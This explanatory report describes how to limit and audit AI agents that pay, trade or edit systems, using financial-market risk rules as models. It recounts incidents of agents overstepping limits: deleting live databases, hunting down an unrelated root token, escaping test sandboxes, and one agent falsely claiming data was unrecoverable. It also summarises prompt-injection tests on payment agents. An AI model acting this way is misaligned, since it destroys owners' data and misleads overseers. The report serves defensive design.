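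*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an academic study of how software practitioners supervise AI assistants, reports that 50.5% of survey respondents limited what an agent could do before it started, for example by blocking access to some directories or commands. It also found that 52.3% checked the result once the agent had finished, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. One participant complained that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI", which is a reason for light supervision unrelated to competition.

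The surveys with the most alarming results come from companies that sell AI or advice about it. IBM surveyed 2,000 technology executives between January and April 2026, according to Rallies' *IBM Study*. The trade publication Frontier Enterprise reports that 80% said their chief executive was driving their AI programme, 77% said adoption was already outpacing governance, and 11% felt fully ready for the number of agents they expected within a year. It also reports that 70% said teams were deploying "technology faster than IT can track", but this concerns technology in general, and IT departments have made the same complaint for decades.

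Deloitte, a consultancy, found in 2026 that 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years and 21% had a "mature" model for governing them. The survey covered 3,235 leaders at director level or above in 24 countries, according to Shadow AI Watch. These figures don't quite show that companies will deploy agents before their controls are ready. A company that plans to deploy in 2028 could build its controls in 2027, and a governance model that a respondent calls immature might still stop a bad payment.

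Hardly any of these questions mention competitors. A mandate from the chief executive may come from fear of a rival, but it may also come from a wish to cut costs or please investors. The survey of business decision-makers gives more direct evidence of competitive pressure, since 87% wanted faster authorisation to stay competitive, but wanting faster approval is not the same as skipping a control.

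Executives may also have personal reasons to hurry. Fair Play Talks reports that 80% of chief executives in a Harris Poll survey for the software company Dataiku thought their job would be at risk by the end of 2026 if their AI strategy failed. In the terms of the example, a chief executive who waits while a rival deploys may lose their job over the 5, while shareholders bear most of L. The same fear could also make executives more cautious, since a public accident can cause a strategy to fail. Overall, the surveys are fair evidence that many companies lack controls they themselves think they need. It is plausible that competition contributes to those gaps, but nobody has measured the link well.

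### Firms that hold back

Companies give agents far less freedom than they would if competition always outweighed caution. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable. Teams interviewed for the study often delayed a release to customers and deployed the agent to their own employees first, where mistakes did less harm and someone was at hand to notice them. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and at events for people who build agents, so careful teams may be overrepresented. This caution also did not extend to every control, since 75% of teams in the study did not use formal benchmarks.

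Larger companies seem to show similar restraint. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports a survey of 500 enterprises by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The survey's sponsors conclude that "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling". But lack of demand may explain some of this restraint. One technology executive told the newspaper that most companies cannot yet justify the most powerful agents.

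Incidents may have added to the caution. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several from July and August 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which went unnoticed for months. The share of organisations that expected to keep human review doubled in VentureBeat's August survey, just after the first disclosures, though the timing at most suggests a link.

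### Whether a firm's own losses are discipline enough

This restraint could mean that companies need no outside pressure, because a careless one loses money and customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formalises this argument using a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing companies, which bear the cost of its accidents. In this market, a company that invests in safety lowers its own costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competition generally leads the companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit.

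Tsoy's result is a good reply to the claim that competition must always erode safety. In terms of the two-firm example, though, Tsoy assumes that the deploying company bears L and leaves out the reward for going first. Safety investment in the model, such as collecting more training data, never delays a launch, so neither firm can earn the 14 by launching first. Tsoy also restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

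The discipline argument works in the example only if L is above 5, or above 4 with some confidence that the rival will wait. A loss that large is plausible for an agent that pays invoices, because the company loses its own money when the agent gets one wrong. It is much less plausible when the harm falls on others. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the models broke into the systems of other organisations that had no say in the tests.

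Concern about reputation may not fill the gap. In DSIT's survey, only 3% of businesses that had identified a cyber breach or attack said it had damaged their reputation, and 5% said it had cost them revenue or share value. The typical business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0. Most of these incidents were phishing attempts, many of which presumably failed, and an agent that wipes a customer's records would attract more attention. But a company looking at its own past incidents would have little reason to set L high.

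Knight is a harder case for the discipline argument because the firm itself bore the loss, and the risk of losing more than $460 million should have deterred it. But a firm acts on the loss it expects. If Knight's managers had put the chance of such a failure at one in a thousand, the expected loss would have been about $460,000, which is easy to ignore when much more business is at stake. This probability is hypothetical, and no record shows that anyone at Knight estimated one. Making companies pay for the harm they cause raises L only for those that foresee the accident. A ban on deploying without controls, like the American ban on unchecked market access, also binds companies that underestimate their own risk, and it removes the chance to earn 14 by going first.

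## Limits checked before each action

The American Market Access Rule ended "unfiltered" access, in which brokers let customers send orders to an exchange without checking them first. The rule also lists what brokers must check, which makes it a good starting point for anyone writing limits for an agent.

### What the Market Access Rule covers

The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to set a total credit or capital limit for each customer and for itself, and to reject any order that would exceed one of these limits. The broker must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong, either individually or over a short period.

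One respondent to the SEC's consultation proposed counting only completed trades towards a customer's limit. The SEC refused, explaining in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) that rapid orders can build up exposure very quickly. A customer with a $1 million limit who has sent ten orders for $100,000 each has therefore reached the limit, even if none of the orders has been filled. Because some trading strategies involve cancelling most orders, a broker may count unfilled orders at less than their full value if it has a reasonable model of how often they are filled and keeps checking the model.

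A broker may also divide a customer's limit among exchanges. With five exchanges and a $1 million limit, each gets $200,000, and the broker cannot move the unused part of one exchange's share to another. Similarly, a company running five copies of an agent can give each copy a fifth of the budget, which is simple but can leave part of the budget unused, or make all five share one counter.

Checks on an order's price and size can catch mistakes that a limit on total value misses. In the SEC's example, someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 types in 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on value would miss the mistake, but a comparison with the market price would catch it. Duplicate orders are harder to catch because customers sometimes send identical orders on purpose. When brokers raised this objection, the SEC told them to consider each customer's type and trading history.

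The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a customer cannot raise its own limit. The same principle matters even more for agents, since a spending cap does not limit an agent that can edit the file where the cap is stored.

The rule does not give any figures, so each broker chooses its own thresholds. *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a summary of a report by the body that oversees American brokers, lists unreasonable credit and capital thresholds among the faults found at firms. Presumably many were too high to stop much.

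### The five checks in RTS 6

The European rules are more specific. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires the five checks below. The right-hand column is an analogy and has no legal force.

| Check | What it limits in trading | Rough equivalent for an agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders priced outside a set range | A bill far above the supplier's usual price |
| Maximum order value | The money in one order | A cap on each payment |
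| Maximum order volume | The number of shares in one order | A cap on the quantity of goods in one purchase |
| Maximum message limit | New orders, changes and cancellations sent to the venue | A cap on requests to the bank per minute |
| Repeated execution throttle | The number of times a strategy runs | A cap on payments before the agent switches off |

The limits on value and volume only partly overlap. An order for a million shares at one cent each costs $10,000, which many value limits would allow, but it may be far more shares than anyone normally trades.

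The throttle is the most useful of the five against a runaway loop, because it works even if every order looks normal. After a set number of repeats, the system switches off and stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

ESMA expects firms to apply all five to every instrument they trade by algorithm. A firm that leaves out a check because it is irrelevant, or because another check serves the same purpose, must justify this in its annual self-assessment. Firms also must not rely only on the trading venue's checks. Likewise, a company whose AI agent makes payments should set its own daily transfer limit even if its bank has one, because the bank chose its limit without knowing what the agent was supposed to pay.

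### Who may lift a block

ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 covers what happens when a limit stops something that someone wants to do, a problem that any company with an agent will face. It says that trading, risk management and compliance staff should set the hard limits together. A trader may not override a hard limit, even with another person's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit itself. Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change.

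Under Article 15, a firm may submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, for one specific trade, if risk management verifies it and a designated person authorises it. The trading desk cannot lift the block itself. If it could, the block would stop only the orders that the desk already agreed were wrong. For AI agents, the equivalent of the desk is the team that launched the agent and has targets to meet.

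Soft blocks should have lower thresholds and warn both the trader and the staff who monitor trading. ESMA recommends that overriding one should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, and that repeated warnings should alert the monitoring staff. This still depends on someone reading the warnings, and a Citigroup trader overrode a series of them just before the Nordic flash crash of 2022. With an agent, the warning has to go to a person, because an agent that can respond to the warning itself can override the block without human review.

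Slicing can defeat a limit, whether a trader does it on purpose or software does it by mistake, so ESMA wants limits on the parent order and on each child order, along with a running total of the child orders. Suppose a customer wants 100,000 shares, and the firm allows at most 500,000 in a parent order and 5,000 in a child order. If someone types 1,000,000 by mistake, the parent limit stops the order. If the slicing software produces a child order for 50,000, the child limit stops it. But if the software gets stuck and keeps sending orders for 5,000, each one passes and the parent order is still correct, so only the running total, which Knight lacked in 2012, can stop the software at 100,000.

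ESMA expects firms to base their limits on quantitative data and to test them before use, after a major change to the software that runs them, and after any event that suggests they failed. Firms should also record how often each limit triggers. A limit that never triggers may be too loose to matter, and if one triggers every day, people learn to lift it without thinking.

### A payment repeated 500 times

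In a hypothetical example, an agent pays a company's suppliers, and the company caps each payment at 10,000 euros. The company owes one supplier 9,000 euros, but a fault makes the agent send that payment 500 times. The table shows what each check would do on its own, assuming the company makes no other payments that day.

| Check | Payments sent | Total sent (euros) | Overpaid (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
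| Cap of 10,000 euros per payment | 500 | 4,500,000 | 4,491,000 |
| Daily total of 200,000 euros | 22 | 198,000 | 189,000 |
| Switch-off after ten payments | 10 | 90,000 | 81,000 |
| Match with approved invoices | 1 | 9,000 | 0 |

The cap per payment doesn't stop any of the payments, because each one is within it. The daily limit stops the 23rd payment, which would have brought the day's total to 207,000 euros. Matching each payment with an approved invoice stops the first duplicate, because that invoice has already been paid in full.

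The other checks are still necessary because matching relies on the invoice records being right. If a fraudster gets 500 false invoices approved, every payment matches, and the daily total then limits the damage. But the daily total resets at midnight, whereas a switch-off like the European throttle does not reset by itself. If nobody notices the problem, the agent sends another 198,000 euros the next day and gets through all 500 payments in 23 days.

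The company can also cap the total paid in a run, as with a parent order. If the approved invoices due that week come to 60,000 euros, a cap at that amount would stop the seventh payment.

For each payment that the agent proposes, software outside the agent could run the following check:

1. Look up the invoice, the supplier and the day's running total in the company's own records. If any of these is missing, refuse.
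2. If the supplier is not on the approved list, or the payment is above 10,000 euros, refuse.
3. If the payment is more than the company still owes on the invoice, refuse.
4. If the payment would take the running total above 200,000 euros, refuse.
5. If the agent has already made its permitted number of payments, disable it until a designated person turns it on again.
6. Otherwise, add the payment to the running total, record it against the invoice, and only then send it.

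If the software waits for the bank's confirmation before it updates the total, a fault can quickly send many payments while the total still looks low. RTS 6 addresses the same problem by requiring firms to count every order as soon as they send it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that records a reservation for an agent's action before the action runs. If the result is unknown, the reservation stays, so the agent cannot simply try again. When several agents share a limit, the software must also finish checking and recording one payment before it checks the next. Otherwise two agents could both read a total of 195,000 euros, each send 4,000, and together exceed the limit.

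Designers also have to choose what happens when the check itself fails. Sankar and colleagues' software refuses the action if it lacks the evidence it needs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, instead let the action through if the check crashed, so that bugs in the checks wouldn't block good actions. That may be reasonable in an experiment, but for payments it is better to refuse, even though a broken check then delays every supplier.

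Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested the approved list in step 2 against prompt injection, using a rule that an agent may pay only people whom the user has named or already paid. In simulated banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of attempts without the rules and in none with them. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks that difference could be chance. The rule blocked a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, as is normal with a new supplier. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the payment the attacker had asked for to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

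Companies are starting to sell limits like these. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that financial technology companies including Ramp and Mercury are giving agents corporate cards to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies. A card limit is easy to enforce, but PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within it and still exceed its purchasing authority. For example, an agent told to buy printer paper with a 5,000-euro card can spend 4,000 euros on chairs.

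The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to record a shopping agent's authority to buy. Before buying, the agent obtains signed "mandates" for the purchase and the payment, and the merchant receives cryptographic proof that the agent may make the purchase. The merchant can check this proof, much as a broker checks a customer's order, but a person who signs without paying attention may authorize a purchase they don't want.

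### What limits did to two trading agents

The best direct test of trading-style limits on AI agents is *TradeGauntlet*, published in November 2026. It put two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in charge of an account in a simulated market for a single security. Every 60 seconds of a 12-minute session, the model received the current orders, its own trades and the reasons for any rejections, and then sent new orders. In some sessions it had to buy 40 lots (units of the security) cheaply, and in others it acted as a market maker.

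The researchers compared sessions with no limits, with a per-order gate and with an aggregate gate. The per-order gate rejected any order more than twice the quantity other traders typically offered at the best price. It also rejected orders that would spread the account over three prices on one side of the market, or trade against the account's own orders. The aggregate gate added to these checks a running total of the account's unfilled orders on each side. In half of the sessions, the prompt also included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. They ran 1,680 sessions, 1,440 of them with Haiku. They did not test Sonnet with the per-order gate alone.

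Neither model set off an alert for improper trading in the buying task. When they acted as market makers, their only fault was trading with themselves, which can create a false impression of activity. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions without a gate or a reminder. The reminder reduced this to 2 of 30, and the aggregate gate reduced it to none. Haiku did it in 3 of 240 sessions without a gate and in none with a gate.

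The zeros show that the software worked, but they don't measure the model's judgement, because the gate rejects every order that would trade with the account's own orders. The gate rejected 16 such orders from Sonnet, which kept submitting them.

The aggregate gate reduced the amount that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. Little of this reduction came from the running total, which accounted for only 9 of the 89 rejections, while the rule against using a third price accounted for 63. A company that looked only at the overall reduction might have loosened the running total and kept the rule that caused most of the rejections. In the buying task, the running total reduced the share of its order that Haiku completed by about 5 percentage points. The reminder also reduced Haiku's trading as a market maker, with no detectable benefit.

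The aggregate gate's running total was still useful against a scripted trader that tried to move the price with orders it meant to cancel, then traded on the other side. The per-order gate would have rejected a single order for 60 lots but accepted six orders for 10 lots each in all 40 sessions. The aggregate gate stopped the pattern every time and turned the script's profit into a loss.

The running total helped less against cleverer strategies. The researchers used a search program to look for schedules of orders that would profit without triggering an alert, with price movements modelled on real Nasdaq data. They estimated that the running total removed roughly 40% of the gain, based on the best schedules found with and without it. Halving the permitted total removed about 60%, but it also shut a large, legitimate market maker out of trading almost entirely. There may be no setting that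 stops manipulation without restricting honest traders.

These results come from a simulation with one account and two models from one company. They are good evidence that a running total closes a gap left by per-order limits, but weaker evidence of how much either control would cost in a real market.

### Checking orders by machine proof

A more ambitious proposal is to let an agent act only when a computer can prove that the action complies with the rules. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes such a system for financial firms. Compliance staff write a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the capital available that day. An AI model translates it into Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When an agent proposes an order, the system tries to prove that the order complies, and blocks it if the proof fails.

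The paper presents a design and a three-stage plan for introducing it, but no test of the system. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's work on Cedar, a language for access permissions, not from trading. No evidence yet supports its promise that firms would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". For a rule like the 10% limit, a proof also adds little beyond comparing two numbers.

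Sankar and colleagues tested a related system in November 2026 and made more modest claims for it. They wrote 45 rules in Lean for simulated customer-service agents at a shop, an airline and a telephone company, and proved that their software applies the rules exactly as written. They then ran five versions of Qwen, a family of open models, through 278 conversations each. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the check and none with it. Their task success rate fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the software only refused an action. When it also told the agent which rule the action broke, the rate was 70.9%, and the difference from the unguarded agents was no longer statistically significant.

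The explanations also made the agents less likely to retry a blocked action. One of the smaller models tried each blocked action about 1.9 times when it received a bare refusal and 1.4 times when it received an explanation. Since an agent may look for a way round a rejection, pointing it towards a permitted route seems better.

The proof does not establish that the rules are right. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a study of a similar rule-based check, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Sankar and colleagues used a language model to draft their rules and corrected them by hand, and they acknowledge that the proofs would not catch a mistake made in this process. Their guarantee also fails if the software receives false information, such as who owns an order, or if the agent can bypass the check.

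Language models often make mistakes when they write the rules. Yu and colleagues had one turn an airline's written policy into 79 candidate rules, and 37% had structural defects. For example, the policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else, but the resulting rule blocked every tool, including those for identifying customers, until the agent had done so. Their program found such defects without a proof system or another AI model. With the corrected rules in place, the share of the agent's changes to bookings and records that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The 66.3% figure is based on a strict reading of when a customer has confirmed a change, and a looser reading gives 36.8%.

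Rules written by hand can be wrong too. Reddy and colleagues wrote four for an airline agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, mostly because of one rule about which bookings customers may cancel. That rule was right all 161 times it blocked something, but another was right only 5% of the time. The overall success rate doesn't show this difference, which is a good argument for ESMA's advice to keep separate statistics on each limit.

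The same experiment suggests that checks are worth building where the software doesn't already enforce the rules. The airline's software would carry out any properly formed request, even one that broke the airline's policy, and 78% of the failures the researchers saw produced no error message. The additional checks made little difference in a simulated shop whose software already refused forbidden changes.

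### Actions without a price or a size

Other checks can replace price or size limits for e-mails, contracts and changes to programs, and trading firms use some of these checks. RTS 6 requires firms to block a trader's orders of any size in instruments the trader has no permission to trade. The Market Access Rule similarly bans orders for restricted securities.

For agents, the most general substitute is to refuse any action that isn't on a list of permitted actions. A company can also limit how often an agent acts, as message limits do in trading, and how many people or records each action affects. The entries below are illustrative.

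| Action | Limits that software can apply | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sending e-mail | Approved recipients, messages per hour, people reached per day | One message promises a refund that the company does not owe |
| Agreeing a contract | Approved partners and standard texts, total value, length of the commitment | A clause in a partner's standard text makes the company liable for large losses |
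| Changing software | Permitted folders, number of files or servers affected | One changed line switches off a safety check |
| Deleting data | Records per request, customers affected | The few deleted records were the only copies |

Counting the people affected is probably the most useful of these, because it can limit the harm from e-mails as a running total limits the harm from payments. If an agent sends a wrong price to 40,000 customers, the company may have to honour it or explain itself to all of them. If the agent can write to only 50 customers a day without further approval, the company can afford the same mistake. The count does not help when a single message does the damage. It is also a poor guide to software, where a small change, such as Knight's reused flag, can matter more than a large one.

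Lists of permitted actions are stricter, but they can stop an agent from doing its job. In a second experiment by Sankar and colleagues, agents under deliberate attack could read records but not change them. Attacks made directly through the instructions to the agent succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required a change. On the telephone company's tasks, which rarely required a change, success stayed at about 75%. A read-only list is therefore practical for an agent that looks things up, but not for one that makes bookings.

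General-purpose tools are especially hard to check before they run. A shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, can list some files or erase all of them, and software cannot reliably work out beforehand what a given command will do. Sankar and colleagues' system refused tools of this kind, and calls to them made up 13% of those it blocked during attacks. A company that wants its agent to write software may not be able to refuse the shell without replacing it with narrower tools, such as one that only runs tests.

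Rules can't measure harm that lies in the meaning of a text. In the customer-service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded conversations, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. In the medical tasks, attacks meant to distort a diagnosis or make the agent ignore a patient's allergies also often succeeded, because the agent could do the harm without using a tool.

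The remaining option is to have a second AI model read the text. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checker that receives the company's policy, the conversation and the agent's proposed action. It checks whether the action meets each requirement, then allows or blocks it. Such a checker can detect that an e-mail promises a refund, which counting recipients cannot do. It is also slower, and Yu and colleagues found that their own version added 74% to the running time of their simulations. A more serious problem is that it can misread a text just as the agent can, and because it reads the same conversation, a planted instruction that misleads the agent may mislead the checker too. A company can reasonably use one to screen e-mails that already go only to approved recipients in small numbers, but should not let it replace those limits.

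## Restricting what an agent can reach and undoing what it did

A check on payments works only if every payment passes through it. If an agent finds a second key to the bank account, it can pay without the check running. The deployer therefore has to control what the agent can reach, and should also be able to reverse what it does.

### Identity, credentials and permissions

A retailer that wants an agent to pay suppliers could let it log in as the head of accounts. This takes a minute to set up, but it lets the agent do everything that person can do, such as adding suppliers or reading salaries. The bank's log then records every payment as made by the head of accounts, and the retailer cannot lock out the agent without also locking out the employee.

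It is better to give the agent its own identity, with an account and a cryptographic key that nobody else uses. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries recommend this for every agent, along with a register of approved agents. Other systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on the register.

The key should also expire when the job ends, because anyone who finds a permanent key in a forgotten file, including another agent, can use it. For high-impact actions, the agencies want systems to issue a key only when it is needed. Expiry doesn't prevent mistakes during the job, since an agent with a fifteen-minute key can still delete a database in the first minute.

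The agencies also recommend least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. These permissions have to specify which systems the agent can use and what it can do in each. For example, the retailer's agent needs to read the list of approved suppliers but not to edit it.

An agent can also let people do things they don't have permission to do themselves. In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent broad access to its computers so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs, which that person could not have done alone. Security specialists call this a confused deputy. One remedy is to let the agent do only what both it and the person asking have permission to do.

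Software developers normally test changes on a copy of the system, often called a staging environment, before they change the live one. An agent whose credentials work only on the copy cannot damage the live system. If an agent must work on a live system, the deployer can remove destructive commands from its tools or delay when those commands take effect.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds software from a customer's instructions, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

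These instructions were only text for the model to read, and nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. The agent had access to the live database even though it was doing development work.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, show that the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Anyone in Lemkin's position should look up the recovery options or call the provider, because the agent's account of whether the damage is permanent is unreliable.

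Lemkin asked how anyone could use the product on a live system if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also introduced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most valuable change because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

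### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

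PocketOS had not given the agent an access token for this. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the company's whole Railway account. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

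The agent's instructions banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected and had not checked. A model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, though Crane calls this one a confession. The token and the missing confirmation are better documented, and either would be dangerous with any agent.

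PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the rest of the data.

The customer got all its deleted data back, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also describes the data as restored, and adds that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement. The data presumably came from the "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site, whether or not the customer sets up backups.

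Crane wrote that Railway offered only tokens that were "effectively root", meaning that they could do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project that can be restricted to one environment, but concedes that Railway's design made the broadest the easiest to create. Even a narrower token might not have protected PocketOS. If the company needed to manage the domains of its live service, a token restricted to the live environment could still have reached the live database. The token also had to exclude deletion, and the permissions by type of operation that Crane demands would allow this.

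A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program that sent the same request directly deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Other companies should look for the same gap, because many website protections exist only in the pages people use, and an agent doesn't have to go through those pages.

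### Other deletions in 2026

On 4 November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted the current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). The job only required editing files, but Claude also had permission to delete them. Baude recovered everything because the storage service Dropbox keeps old versions of files, and Claude could not reach those.

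*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) quotes part of Claude's apology to the professor, Baude: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Baude published the story as a warning about using AI for mundane tasks. The warning is apt because someone who would never give an agent access to a bank account might well let it tidy a folder.

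Cross also describes a case from September in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions allowed it to change only a test copy. The copy contained a Windows directory junction, a folder entry that points to another folder, and the agent reached the real files through it. A deployer can check whether a test copy is separate by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to change a harmless live file, which should fail.

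It is hard to tell how common such losses are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage. Its count covers only known cases, and calculating a rate would also require the number of agents in use. The cases above are well known partly because the victims had an audience.

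### The guidance of May 2026

The five-country guidance appeared on 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion, though the agencies must have written most of it earlier. CISA, the American cyber security agency, wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The agencies sort the risks of agents into five kinds.

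| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments with the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | The system around the agent is set up insecurely | Software checks a permission once at start-up and keeps relying on the old answer |
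| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent that must keep a system running switches off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread each other's faults | One agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace who or what caused an action | Several agents share a payment decision and their separate logs do not explain the error |

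The PocketOS case involved at least three of these risks. The token was a privilege risk, keeping the backups on the same volume was a design risk, and the agent's decision to delete something to fix a login problem was a behaviour risk. A deployer can address the first two without understanding the model, which may be why the agencies put so much emphasis on permissions.

They first tell deployers to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information, and never to give them "broad or unrestricted access". They also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a repetitive process that has little value. Before introducing an agent, a company should have basic security in place, such as least privilege, keys that expire and a tested incident response plan. It should widen the agent's access only after that, and in steps.

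Taken literally, the first instruction would rule out many of the agents that companies already use, since paying suppliers is not low-risk. The agencies seem to expect this, because they also give advice on high-impact actions. They say a person should approve these actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They also ask companies to classify actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility.

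The guidance is not binding. It contains more than a hundred recommendations, with little indication of which matter most and no figures on how well any of them work. A small company like PocketOS could not adopt them all. The deletion cases suggest starting with the keys an agent could find, then the separation of test and live systems, and then the backups.

### Backups, delayed deletion and payment holds

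A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it. PocketOS had backups, but one request deleted them along with the data. Backups should be kept in a separate account, under a key that the agent cannot find on any machine it uses. The agencies recommend isolating logs in a similar way so that agents cannot alter them.

The age of the backup determines how much data a company loses. If backups run nightly, a deletion at five in the afternoon destroys at most a day's work. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the developer could recover only part of the data from backups.

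Companies also need to practise restoring their data, because a backup can fail without anyone noticing. The makers of a Swedish television series lost a finished season weeks before its release and had to edit it again from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the programme director blamed a failed backup system. A working backup would have saved the season whether an AI agent deleted it, as sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet, or "the human factor" was to blame, as the broadcaster TV4 said.

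Reversing a delayed deletion is quicker than restoring data from backup because the system only hides the data at first and erases it when the delay ends. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a database on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, and a company that closes at weekends won't discover the loss until Monday. A seven-day delay would be safer. The agent must also lack permission to end the delay early, or it could erase the data permanently before anyone noticed.

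An agent can do just as much damage by overwriting data as by deleting it. If it sets every customer's balance to zero, a delay on deletion doesn't help, because nothing was deleted. Version history, which made it possible to recover Baude's notes, also protects against overwriting, but it uses more storage.

A payment hold applies the same idea to money. Suppose the retailer's agent can only place payments in a queue, which the bank releases at four o'clock the next afternoon. If a fault makes the agent queue one invoice 500 times, the accounts department has until then to cancel the 499 duplicates. The delay does almost no harm for invoices due in 30 days, but a hold is less suitable for an agent that buys plane tickets, because the price may change overnight. A person, or a program that compares the queue with the approved invoices, also has to check the queue every day, or the mistaken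 payments will still go out.

### How exchanges cancel erroneous trades

Stock exchanges have long been able to undo automated mistakes, but they do so sparingly. Nasdaq's rule on "clearly erroneous" trades, quoted in Treasury & Risk (2012), covers those "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution". The exchange decides based on the price, so a trade that a firm made entirely by accident stands if the price was reasonable.

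Exchanges once had more freedom in choosing the threshold. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and shares in the brewer Boston Beer fell from $56 to as little as one cent before returning to $56. Late that day the exchanges Nasdaq and NYSE Arca announced that they would cancel trades more than 60% away from the last price before the collapse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010). Buyers could not have known when they traded that a purchase at half the earlier price would stand but one at a third of it would be cancelled.

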